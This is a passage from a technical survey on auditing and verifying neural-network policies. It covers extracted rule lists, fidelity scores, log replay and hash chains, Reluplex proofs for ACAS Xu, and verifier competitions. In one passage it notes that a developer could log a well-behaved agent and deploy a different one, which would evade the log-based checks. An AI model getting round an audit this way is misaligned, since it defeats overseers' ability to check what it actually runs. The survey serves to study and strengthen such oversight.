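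AXSGC first explains the network's prediction for each paper separately. It finds a set of words in particular papers that guarantees the network's answer, whatever happens to the other words. Removing any word from the set would break that guarantee. AXSGC then trains a tree on conditions such as "this word, in a paper one link away, is part of the explanation". Finding these sets is fast only because the network is linear, meaning that it just adds up weighted words.

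Three things weaken the comparison. LogicXGNN was built to classify whole graphs, not single papers within one. The AXSGC rules are also hard to use without the network, because a reader must compute the network's explanation for a new paper before checking whether a rule applies to it. On Cora, these explanations have a median of 32 word-and-paper pairs and a maximum of 2,426. Finally, each explanation keeps words that favour the topic the network has already chosen, so it contains information about the answer the tree is supposed to predict. This may account for some of the 90.7 percent. The LogicXGNN result does not have this problem, and it shows that a description with 318 rules can still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

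### NeuroRule's short rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) challenges the trade-off more directly. Its program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and improves it over 200 generations by recombining and mutating the better ones. A rule set does well if it gives the same answers as a trained network. In a second version, the program also favours rule sets with fewer conditions and keeps those with the best combinations of agreement and brevity.

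The task was to diagnose breast cancer, heart disease or diabetes from tables of clinical data. These averages come from ten runs with networks trained on the middle 90 percent of the data, which leaves out cases with extreme values:

| Dataset | Conditions, agreement only | Conditions, with brevity | Accuracy, agreement only | Accuracy, with brevity | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
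| Breast cancer | 73.3 | 1.9 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Heart disease | 75.0 | 6.5 | 87.6% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Diabetes | 101.2 | 13.9 | 71.2% | 71.6% | 72.6% |

Across all the experiments, the average number of conditions fell from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 13.9. Kodavanti and colleagues say that the shorter rule sets generally performed better, but in their figures accuracy appears to have stayed about the same. In 18 comparisons, including those on extreme cases, it rose in eight, fell in nine and did not change in one, and it never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. The extra conditions in the long rule sets apparently did not improve accuracy.

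This result is less surprising in light of Rudin's argument that simple models often do well when outcomes are noisy, as they are with illness. All three problems have only two possible answers, and the networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The network may not even have been necessary, because the program produced rule sets with 3 to 11 conditions and similar accuracy when it learned from the real diagnoses instead and also favoured brevity.

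Like Trieu and Son's figures, these are accuracies, so they don't show how often the rules agree with the network. On diabetes, agreement could be anywhere from 44 to 99 percent. NeuroRule is therefore good evidence that a short rule set can replace a network for this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that it can describe the network.

An outside auditor may also have the network but not its training data. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by drawing random inputs and recording the network's answers to them, much as TREPAN does. On ordinary cases, the resulting rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate than rules made with the original data. They think this is because the rules were partly fitted to the network's answers in regions where it had been trained on few real examples and was often wrong. They did not require short rules in this test, so it is unclear whether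 an auditor in this position would get a short rule set.

### The choice of input features

How short a rule can be depends on which inputs it can use. Suppose a Pong agent must move down whenever its paddle is above the ball, and each can be at any of 20 heights. If the policy receives the paddle's height minus the ball's, it needs only one test, whether the result is above zero.

An ordinary tree that receives the two heights separately needs at least 38 questions. No two of the 20 situations in which the heights are equal can share a leaf, because a leaf that covers "both at 3" and "both at 7" also covers "paddle at 7, ball at 3", which requires a different action. By the same reasoning, each of the 19 situations in which the paddle is exactly one step above the ball needs its own leaf. That makes 39 leaves, and a tree with 39 leaves has 38 questions. The behaviour is identical, so all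 the extra length comes from the choice of readings.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes INTERPRETER, a program that adds the difference between every pair of readings to a tree's inputs. Without these differences, even large trees did not come close to the networks' scores on Atari games. Trees of 64 nodes that used them matched or beat the networks on six of eight games. One Pong policy scored 15.5 out of 21 with six tests, whereas VIPER's tree, which got a perfect score, needed 384.

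The number of differences grows with the square of the number of readings. This experiment counted 172 readings for Seaquest, which form 14,706 pairs, and the program ran out of memory on games with this many readings. To avoid this, INTERPRETER removes readings that never change, such as the position of a ladder. Seaquest then has 54 readings, which form 1,431 pairs.

Meaningful readings also let a reader spot mistakes. One of the six tests in the Pong policy used the height of the opponent's paddle. In normal play, that height follows the ball almost perfectly, so the policy could rely on it without losing points. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the height of the ball. The edited policy played equally well in the normal game and still played well in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. They knew where to look because earlier research had found that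 other Pong agents also relied on the opponent's paddle. With only six tests, a careful reader could have noticed the problem anyway, but not if the tree had tested a reading named F13.

Short conditions are sometimes meant for hardware rather than people. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a network with compact rules that fit on a small chip, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The rules refer to sums inside the network, which suits the chip but does not help a reader see how the inputs relate to the answer.

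Someone also has to choose the readings, and a bad choice limits what any policy can learn. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no rule can send the submarine up for air when oxygen runs low. In the INTERPRETER experiments, another program took the positions of objects directly from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no game memory to read, so it would first need a network to find the objects. If that network mistakes a shadow for the ball, even a readable rule will move the paddle to the wrong place, and no one could find the cause by reading the rule.

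## Eight agents with similar rules and different behaviour

An auditor with several agents to examine could save time by checking only one of them, if agents with nearly the same rule lists behave alike. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested this assumption on two control tasks, with eight agents for each. The eight differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the chance events in its training.

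One task was the standard version of cart-pole. As Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* describes it, an agent earns one point per step, and a run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The other was Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing its tip above a line. An agent loses a point for each step this takes, so one that doesn't succeed within 500 steps scores −500.

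### Describing eight agents in the same terms

Liu's rules refer to categories of states instead of exact readings. Before training any agents, Liu ran each task with random actions and used the recorded readings to set the cut points. Three cut points divide each reading into four ranges, and a category is one combination of ranges, such as "cart far left, moving slowly, pole leaning slightly right, swinging fast to the left". Cart-pole has four readings, which gives 4⁴ = 256 categories, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096. All eight agents use the same cut points. When Liu fitted the cut points to each agent separately, the same category could cover different readings for different agents, which made their rules impossible to compare.

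A program reads the log of each agent's training and counts the actions in each category. It writes a rule for a category's most common action if the agent chose that action at least eight times and at least 70 percent of the time. For example, 45 pushes right and 15 left produce the rule "push right" with a confidence of 75 percent, while 40 pushes right and 20 left produce no rule. Each cart-pole agent had 100 to 145 rules at the end.

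To compare two lists, Liu used the Jaccard score:

overlap = (rules in both lists) / (rules in at least one list)

The average similarity between rule lists was 0.56 across all 28 pairs of cart-pole agents. On Acrobot it was only 0.10, so a reader could tell from the lists alone that the agents differed.

### What replaying a log confirms

Rules extracted from a log can be no more accurate than the log itself, so Liu checked the logs in two ways. One was a replay, in which a program restarted the simulator from the recorded starting point, fed in the recorded actions, and compared every state, reward and end-of-run signal with the log. About 1.1 million cart-pole steps and 1.7 million Acrobot steps all matched exactly.

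The other check is a hash chain, which detects later edits. Each record gets a short code computed from its own contents and the previous record's code, so changing one record invalidates every code after it. Liu changed one reward in a copy of a 100,000-decision log without recomputing the codes, and the checker rejected the copy at the first step.

Neither check proves that the person who kept the log was honest. Replay reuses the recorded actions, so it can show how the simulator responds to them but not which network chose them. A developer could log a well-behaved agent, compute a valid hash chain for that log and deploy a different agent.

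### Six properties

Liu argues that "auditability" covers six separate properties, and tested each one:

| Property | What Liu checked | Result | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Does the log replay exactly, with its hash chain intact? | Yes | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Does the compressed log unpack to exactly the original? | Yes | What the policy is, or that the method saves space |
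| Rule coverage | How often does a state in a new run match one of the agent's rules? | 48% of steps on cart-pole | That the rule's action is correct |
| Behavioural agreement | How often do two agents choose the same action in new states? | 51.4% for one cart-pole pair | That the agents share a common policy |
| Composition quality | How well does a policy built from all eight agents' rules perform? | 206 on cart-pole, −443 on Acrobot | That it resolves conflicts between rules in the best way |
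| Value-model reliability | Are models that predict future reward accurate enough to choose actions? | No, on either task | That using them is a sound way to combine agents |

A system can improve on one property while getting worse on another. In a separate cart-pole experiment, Liu made agents follow their own rules during training whenever a rule applied. Coverage rose for all eight agents, from an average of 48 to 76 percent, but the rules' agreement with the network in the states they covered fell from 89 to 68 percent.

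This happened because the forced actions went into the log and counted as evidence for the rules that had forced them. Forced actions made up about 68 percent of the observations behind the final rules. The program never withdrew a rule, because actions that would have contradicted it could no longer appear in the log. An auditor who saw only the coverage figures would have thought the descriptions had improved.

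The label "rule-based policy" can be misleading. In an early trial, Liu required rules to have a confidence of 90 percent, which left so few that a backup network made every decision. The combined policy's score therefore measured only the network's performance.

### Shared rules and different pushes

Liu had predicted that agents with similar rules would also choose the same action in most new states, and tested this on one pair of cart-pole agents, those with seeds 11 and 29. Their lists had 77 rules in common and an overlap of 0.58, and they never gave different actions for the same category. Liu collected 5,000 new states from each agent's runs and compared both agents' choices in all 10,000:

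| Where the states came from | Agent 11, left / right | Agent 29, left / right | Same push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 11's runs | 2,472 / 2,528 | 0 / 5,000 | 2,528 |
| Agent 29's runs | 4,994 / 6 | 2,604 / 2,396 | 2,610 |

The two agents agreed in 51.4 percent of the states, about what chance would give. Each agent divides its pushes almost evenly between the two directions in its own runs, but nearly always pushes in one direction in the other's runs. Guessing the more common push in each agent's runs would be right 51.3 percent of the time, so knowing what one agent would do barely helps predict what the other would do.

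The result is seriously limited because Liu measured only this pair. Agent 11 was one of four agents that scored a perfect 500 on a common set of test runs, while agent 29 had the lowest average of the eight, 131. Two good agents might agree far more often. Still, an auditor who compared the rule lists of agents 11 and 29 would have found 77 shared rules, no contradictions and no sign that agent 29 fails so early.

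An invented example shows how agents with similar rules can behave differently. Two agents each take a single reading, the lean of the pole. Agent A pushes right whenever the pole leans more than 0 degrees to the right, and agent B whenever it leans more than 0.5 degrees to the right. Both often lose control during training, so their logs contain leans spread evenly from 5 degrees left to 5 degrees right.

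| Category | Agent A in the log | Agent B in the log | Rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2.5 degrees | always left | always left | push left |
| −2.5 to 0 | always left | always left | push left |
| 0 to 2.5 | always right | right 80% of the time | push right |
| 2.5 to 5 | always right | always right | push right |

The two rule lists are identical, so their overlap is 1. After training, agent A keeps the lean between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees, and agent B keeps it between 0 and 1. B would push left everywhere in A's range, where A pushes left only half the time. A would push right everywhere in B's range, where B pushes right only half the time. If each agent's states are spread evenly over its range, the two agents agree in 50 percent of them.

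Liu offers this example's coarse categories and different ranges as possible explanations for the real result. Coarse categories may also explain why the cart-pole lists hardly ever contradict each other. An agent's rules also covered only about half of the steps in its new runs, and comparing the lists doesn't show what the agents do in the rest. Finer categories would show more of the differences but could make the lists much longer. With eight ranges per reading, cart-pole would have 4,096 categories instead of 256.

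Agents can also behave identically and still differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same expert's actions and verified by machine that they visited the same states and took the same actions, but the networks differed in which inputs influenced them most. When the environment changed, a policy that combined the networks performed better than individual ones, so the networks no longer all behaved identically. Identical behaviour in one environment therefore doesn't guarantee identical behaviour in another.

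### Sampled actions and top choices

When a network outputs a probability for each action, the agent samples during training, picking actions at random according to these probabilities so that it tries different ones. According to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024), it is common practice to then deploy a version that always takes the most probable action. If a network gives "right" 60 percent and "left" 40 percent in some state, the training log will show many pushes left in that state, but the deployed agent will never push left there.

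On Acrobot, this difference made the rules misleading. Liu had built them from sampled actions but ran the agents on their top choices, and all eight then scored −500. (The agent with the best training record averaged −332 when it sampled.) The combined policy looked up the rules of all eight agents and, when they conflicted, followed the one with the highest confidence. It would have done better to choose among them at random. Liu then kept the logged states, replaced every recorded action with the network's top choice, and built the rules again:

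| Actions used to build the rules | Follow the most confident rule | Choose a matching rule at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | −443 | −187 |
| Top choices | −142 | −234 |

Coverage and the number of conflicts barely changed, so the gain came from recording the right actions. On cart-pole, the rules from sampled actions scored slightly higher (206 points against 191), so the mismatch does not always lower the score.

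The combined rules also scored far better (−142) than every agent whose top choices went into them (−500), so the rules do not describe how any one agent performs.

### Agreement with a model and accuracy about the world

A rule list that matched its network perfectly would repeat all of the network's mistakes. Nor does a close match make a surrogate accurate, as the insurance example from Eshbaugh showed. Another of Eshbaugh's experiments shows that a surrogate's agreement with its network is also a poor guide to which of the two is more accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Agreement here is R², and lower errors are better:

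| Income group | Agreement with the network | Network's error on prices | Surrogate's error on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Agreement is almost the same for the middle and highest groups, but the network is more accurate in the middle group and the surrogate is more accurate in the highest. In the lowest group, agreement is less than half as high, yet the surrogate's accuracy is closer to the network's than in the middle group. The agreement scores alone are not enough to decide which model to trust for expensive homes.

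The same gap appears when a language model does the auditing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra examine models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. The formulas it wrote matched the models' predictions with an average R² of 0.976. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11 percent of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs, so much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was noise.

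### What to request besides a fidelity score

An auditor should ask which inputs produced the score and how well a trivial guess does on them. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested surrogates meant to explain a classifier's output near one chosen input. Their squared error was 0.109 close to that input but 0.054 overall, because only 4 percent of the test points were close to it. Burger also proposes scoring a surrogate against a simple baseline:

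skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement) / (baseline's disagreement)

Suppose an agent pushes right 90 percent of the time. The rule "always push right" then has a fidelity of 0.90, and a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.94 has a skill of only 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.4. For Liu's two cart-pole agents, using one to predict the other's actions gives a skill of about 0.001.

An audit should also report the fidelity score separately for each group of people the system affects. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found differences in fidelity of up to 7 percent between groups. Equal fidelity would not be enough, because Aïvodji and colleagues found that a rule list can agree with a biased model on about 91 percent of cases while appearing much fairer than the model. The auditor therefore needs the network's own decisions for each group.

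For an agent, the auditor should ask for the disagreements themselves and what they cost. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrites a network as a list of logical rules and proves that the reward lost by using the rules is at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, ε is the disagreement rate, weighted by how often the network visits each state, and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 20,000Rε. Total reward can range from −100R to 100R, so the largest possible loss is 200R. The bound reaches that value at a disagreement rate of 1 percent, where it no longer guarantees anything.

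For each disagreement, Garrido-Merchán calculates how much the rules would gain by taking the network's action instead. Weighting these gains by how often the network reaches each state and adding them up gives a much tighter bound. VIPER weights its training examples by a similar measure. On a task with 16,944 states, where an agent must find a key and open a door, this bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter. Computing it exactly requires a complete model of the environment, but an auditor without one can still replay the disagreements and see what follows. Garrido-Merchán also measures disagreement separately over the states visited when the network samples its actions and when it always takes its top choice, so an auditor should ask which version the owner deploys.

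Liu recommends reporting the six properties separately and never averaging them. A log that replays perfectly should not make up for agents that behave differently from what their rules suggest.

The most useful thing an auditor can request is permission to query the deployed system. Liu and Yang hid one flaw in each of 24 models, for example by making the predicted risk too low for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. A short program found all 24, although its programmers knew what kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 percent of those that could be checked failed a test on the model being audited. Most of the reports that failed described real but very small effects, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. With query access,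 an auditor can test each reported problem before asking the owner to fix it.

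## Collision-avoidance networks verified without extracting rules

Queries can reveal a flaw in a network, but they can't show that it has none, because nobody can try every input. Someone who has the weights can use a program to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, without extracting a rule or understanding the network. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is the strongest evidence against the view that people need rules to check what a network has learned.

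### From a lookup table to 45 networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how the ACAS Xu networks were developed. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (stay on course), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the answers in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained a network to replace it. They later switched to 45 smaller networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

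Replacing the table with networks is the reverse of rule extraction. The switch reduced readability only slightly, because although every entry in the table had a plain meaning, nobody could have read 2 gigabytes of entries.

The advisory depends on seven quantities. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) determine which network to use. That network receives the other five: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores each possible advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

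Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested situations.

### How Reluplex searches

A ReLU unit is "on" when it outputs a positive sum and "off" when it outputs zero. If we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can quickly determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

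Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", treats each unit's sum and output as separate numbers that may temporarily contradict each other, so it can start without choosing whether each unit is on or off. It then repairs the contradictions one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each number can take, which often determines whether other units are on or off without a split. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about a tenth of the units, the narrowed ranges often determined the rest.

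Their worked example is a network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

- unit A has the sum x and outputs max(0, x)
- unit B has the sum −x and outputs max(0, −x)
- the network's output is y = A + B

(Katz and colleagues describe y as always equal to x. With these equations it is the absolute value of x, which is the same thing for the positive inputs they consider.)

Suppose someone claims that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a violation, meaning an x in that range with y at 0.5 or more. It starts with every number at zero:

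| x | A's sum | A's output | B's sum | B's output | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too low |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A's output doesn't match its sum |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A's sum doesn't match x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B's sum should be −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The last row is a counterexample, and the search never had to split.

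The program can also prove a true claim, such as that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone would allow y to reach 2. The program therefore splits on unit A. If A is on, x is at least 0, so B is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If A is off, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, so the claim holds. The program needed only two cases instead of four because the state of A determined the state of B.

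Katz and colleagues prove that finding a violating input is NP-complete, the counterpart of Wurm's result on checking rules, so any such program may take too long on some networks. Reluplex still did much better than general-purpose solvers. It answered each of eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks within 93 seconds, while Z3, the solver that Bastani and colleagues used on their trees, answered none of them in four hours.

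### What Reluplex proved and refuted

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the five scores

Here ρ is the distance in feet and θ is the intruder's direction in radians, so 0.06 is about 3.4 degrees off the nose. ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and 3.14 would be exactly opposite. The speeds are in feet per second. Reluplex searched this range for an input that gives "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any of the other four, and found none in any of the 42 networks the property covers. This is property 3 in the table:

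| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" stays under a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
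| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right" | Strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder | "Clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

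One of the two refuted properties revealed a fault in the network, and the other a fault in the specification. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The solver returns a counterexample in both cases, so someone who knows how the system should behave has to decide whether the network or the specification is wrong.

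Property 3 is also weaker than it sounds. The proof shows that the networks don't give the all-clear at the last moment, but not that they advise a turn early enough to help. At the stated speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in under a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

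### The reach of current verifiers

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including the five that Reluplex had failed to settle. They proved 139 and refuted 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing in total on the problems it settled. Some of the gain comes from better hardware.

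The best programs now work mainly with ranges, as in the second half of the two-unit example. They calculate the highest and lowest values each unit can take over a whole region of inputs, and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide to settle it. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at once. Other work builds directly on Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks that process images.

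The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The networks ranged from 275 adjustable numbers to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Kohler and colleagues, testing much smaller networks, found that verification time rose steeply with size. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because some problems on the largest network allow only one pixel to change, and some problems on far smaller networks are hard. One team ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, including 14 percent of the attempts on one classifier.

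The competition's language problems show how far these methods are from verifying language models. One set concerns classifiers that recognise certain questions, such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network, with about 4,000 parameters, that takes those numbers as input. If the language model turns an unusual wording of the question into numbers outside the verified range, the proof does not apply.

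### Single decisions and whole flights

Every ACAS Xu property above concerns a single advisory. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates such single-step guarantees from many-step ones. A single-step check tests whether any input in a given set leads to an unsafe action. A many-step check tests whether any sequence of situations can end in a failure such as a collision, so it also needs a model of how the aircraft move. Most mature tools are single-step, and many-step verification has no standard benchmarks. A policy can pass every single-step check and still fail because small errors build up, much as the cart-pole trees that König and colleagues tested passed a 10-step check and failed later.

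Single-step checks can sometimes prove that a system stays safe over a run of any length. If a set of states contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no single action of the policy leads out of the set, the system can never become unsafe. The standby policies of Anderson and colleagues rely on this argument. The 2026 competition included 12 related problems, in which the network combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a learned description of the safe set. Three programs settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. These systems are small, with two to six numbers describing each state.

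Anderson and colleagues restricted their standby policies to simple linear formulas because they considered it computationally infeasible to verify a network repeatedly during training. This is a good argument for using rules even if no person reads them. Verifiers have become much faster since 2020, which weakens the argument, but it still applies to networks that need minutes or hours per proof.

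Extraction may also be useful for networks with memory. Such a network's behavior depends on its internal state, so a proof has to cover every state that a real history could produce. If the verifier allows for too many states, it will report failures that could never happen. Marzari and colleagues describe one approach that first reduces the network to a machine with a fixed number of states, which is close to what Weiss and colleagues did with L*. Marzari and colleagues list networks with memory, teams of agents and transformers as open problems.

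### Certain and probable guarantees

A formal guarantee covers every input in the stated range, while a probabilistic one limits the probability of failure and often takes much less computation. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping all the inputs on which a policy acts unsafely. Engineers can use such a map to decide where to retrain the policy or hand over to a backup. On a collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 91 percent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without errors, and a probabilistic method found about as much in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 percent.

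Small probabilities add up over a long run. If each decision has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in 200 could be as high as 20 percent. The calculated risk also depends on how likely each input is. If the calculation assumes that near-collisions are rare, the risk can look low even when the policy handles them badly.

### Which limits rules share

Checking extracted rules requires a specification just as much as checking a network does. Someone still has to choose the 1,500 feet and the 0.06 radians. A proof covering many steps also needs a model of the world, which may be only approximate. In one set of competition problems about keeping a small drone stable, the equations of motion come from another network trained to approximate the real ones. Verifying a tree that controlled the same drone would require the same equations.

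Rounding is a bigger problem for networks than for ordinary decision trees, which only compare readings with thresholds and so leave little to round. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact ones would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. When they accepted violations that were off by up to a millionth, the number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 2 to 20 for one program and from 0 to 19 for another. The physics in a many-step proof involves rounding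 whether the policy is a network or a tree.

The verifier can also contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Two researchers produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier only reports "proved", users have to trust that it is correct. Some verifiers therefore also write out a proof that a separate program can check, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for code. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents a method that shrinks these proofs by 37 to 82 percent but adds 7 to 20 percent to the verification time. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Proofs about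 extracted rules also depend on a correct verifier.

Rules have a clearer advantage for understanding the networks. A proof of property 3 does not explain why the networks behave as they do, and a verifier checks only the properties someone specifies. None of the ten properties covered whether the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, and that tendency became relevant only because property 2 failed. A short, faithful rule might have revealed it directly, although Katz and colleagues did not extract any rules to test this. A very long set of rules would probably have been no more help than the lookup table.

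Network verifiers can also check the rules themselves. In another set of competition problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, who proposed these problems, divided the possible situations into regions and approximated the network in each one with a linear formula and a margin of error:

Ax + b + L ≤ network's output ≤ Ax + b + U

Here x describes the situation, A and b are the formula's coefficients, and L and U set the margin. The verifier has to prove that the network stays within the margin everywhere in the region. If it succeeds, a reader can rely on the formula for every input in that region. A fidelity score from a sample of inputs can't guarantee this. A second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the proof covers generated images and may not hold for real ones.

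## People asked to validate behaviour from formal rules

Even after a verifier proves that a rule correctly describes a network's behaviour, someone has to decide whether that behaviour is what people want. Many researchers assume that formal rules make this easy because every symbol has a stated meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *STL*. They showed people a set of rules and asked whether a robot that obeys them will always win a simple game. Participants answered correctly 45 percent of the time.

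### Rules with "always" and "eventually"

The title stands for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how quantities change over time. A signal is any such quantity, such as a robot's distance from an opponent. Basic statements compare a signal with a number, and longer rules combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. Two of the operators matter here:

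- "always (a–b): p" means that p is true at every step from a to b. Logicians write it as G, for "globally".
- "eventually (a–b): p" means that p is true at one or more steps from a to b. Logicians write it as F, for "finally".

Here is an invented example in the style of the experiment. A blue robot plays capture the flag on a grid with nine columns and five rows. It starts at home in column 1, row 3, and the flag is in column 9 of the same row. A red robot stands between them in column 5 and never moves. At each step, the blue robot can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. It wins if it fetches the flag and brings it home within 40 steps. It loses if it runs out of time or comes within one square of the red robot, counting diagonals. Its rules are:

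- eventually (0–20): at the flag
- eventually (0–40): at home
- always (0–40): more than one square from the red robot

This description allows the robot to lose, although it looks like a complete description of a win. A reader who tries it out will soon find a plan that works, in which the robot goes around the red robot along row 1, reaches the flag at step 12 and returns the same way by step 24. But the robot is already at home at step 0, so it satisfies the second rule before it moves. It can then walk to the flag and stay there until time runs out, which loses the game without breaking any rule.

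To repair the rules, their writer has to put one operator inside another:

- eventually (0–20):
  - at the flag, and
  - eventually (0–20): at home
- always (0–40): more than one square from the red robot

The formula for these rules is F₀₋₂₀(flag ∧ F₀₋₂₀ home) ∧ G₀₋₄₀ clear, where ∧ means "and". The inner interval starts when the robot is at the flag, so every plan that satisfies the rules wins. If the robot had only 10 steps to reach the flag, no plan could satisfy the rules, because the detour takes 12.

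### Sixty-two people with 30 rule sets each

Participants chose between the same three answers: the rules guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no plan can satisfy them. Each person judged 30 pairs of a map and a rule set, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale. Before starting, they worked through instructions and practice questions with feedback. They earned 67 cents per correct answer, and the best scorers could earn another $25.

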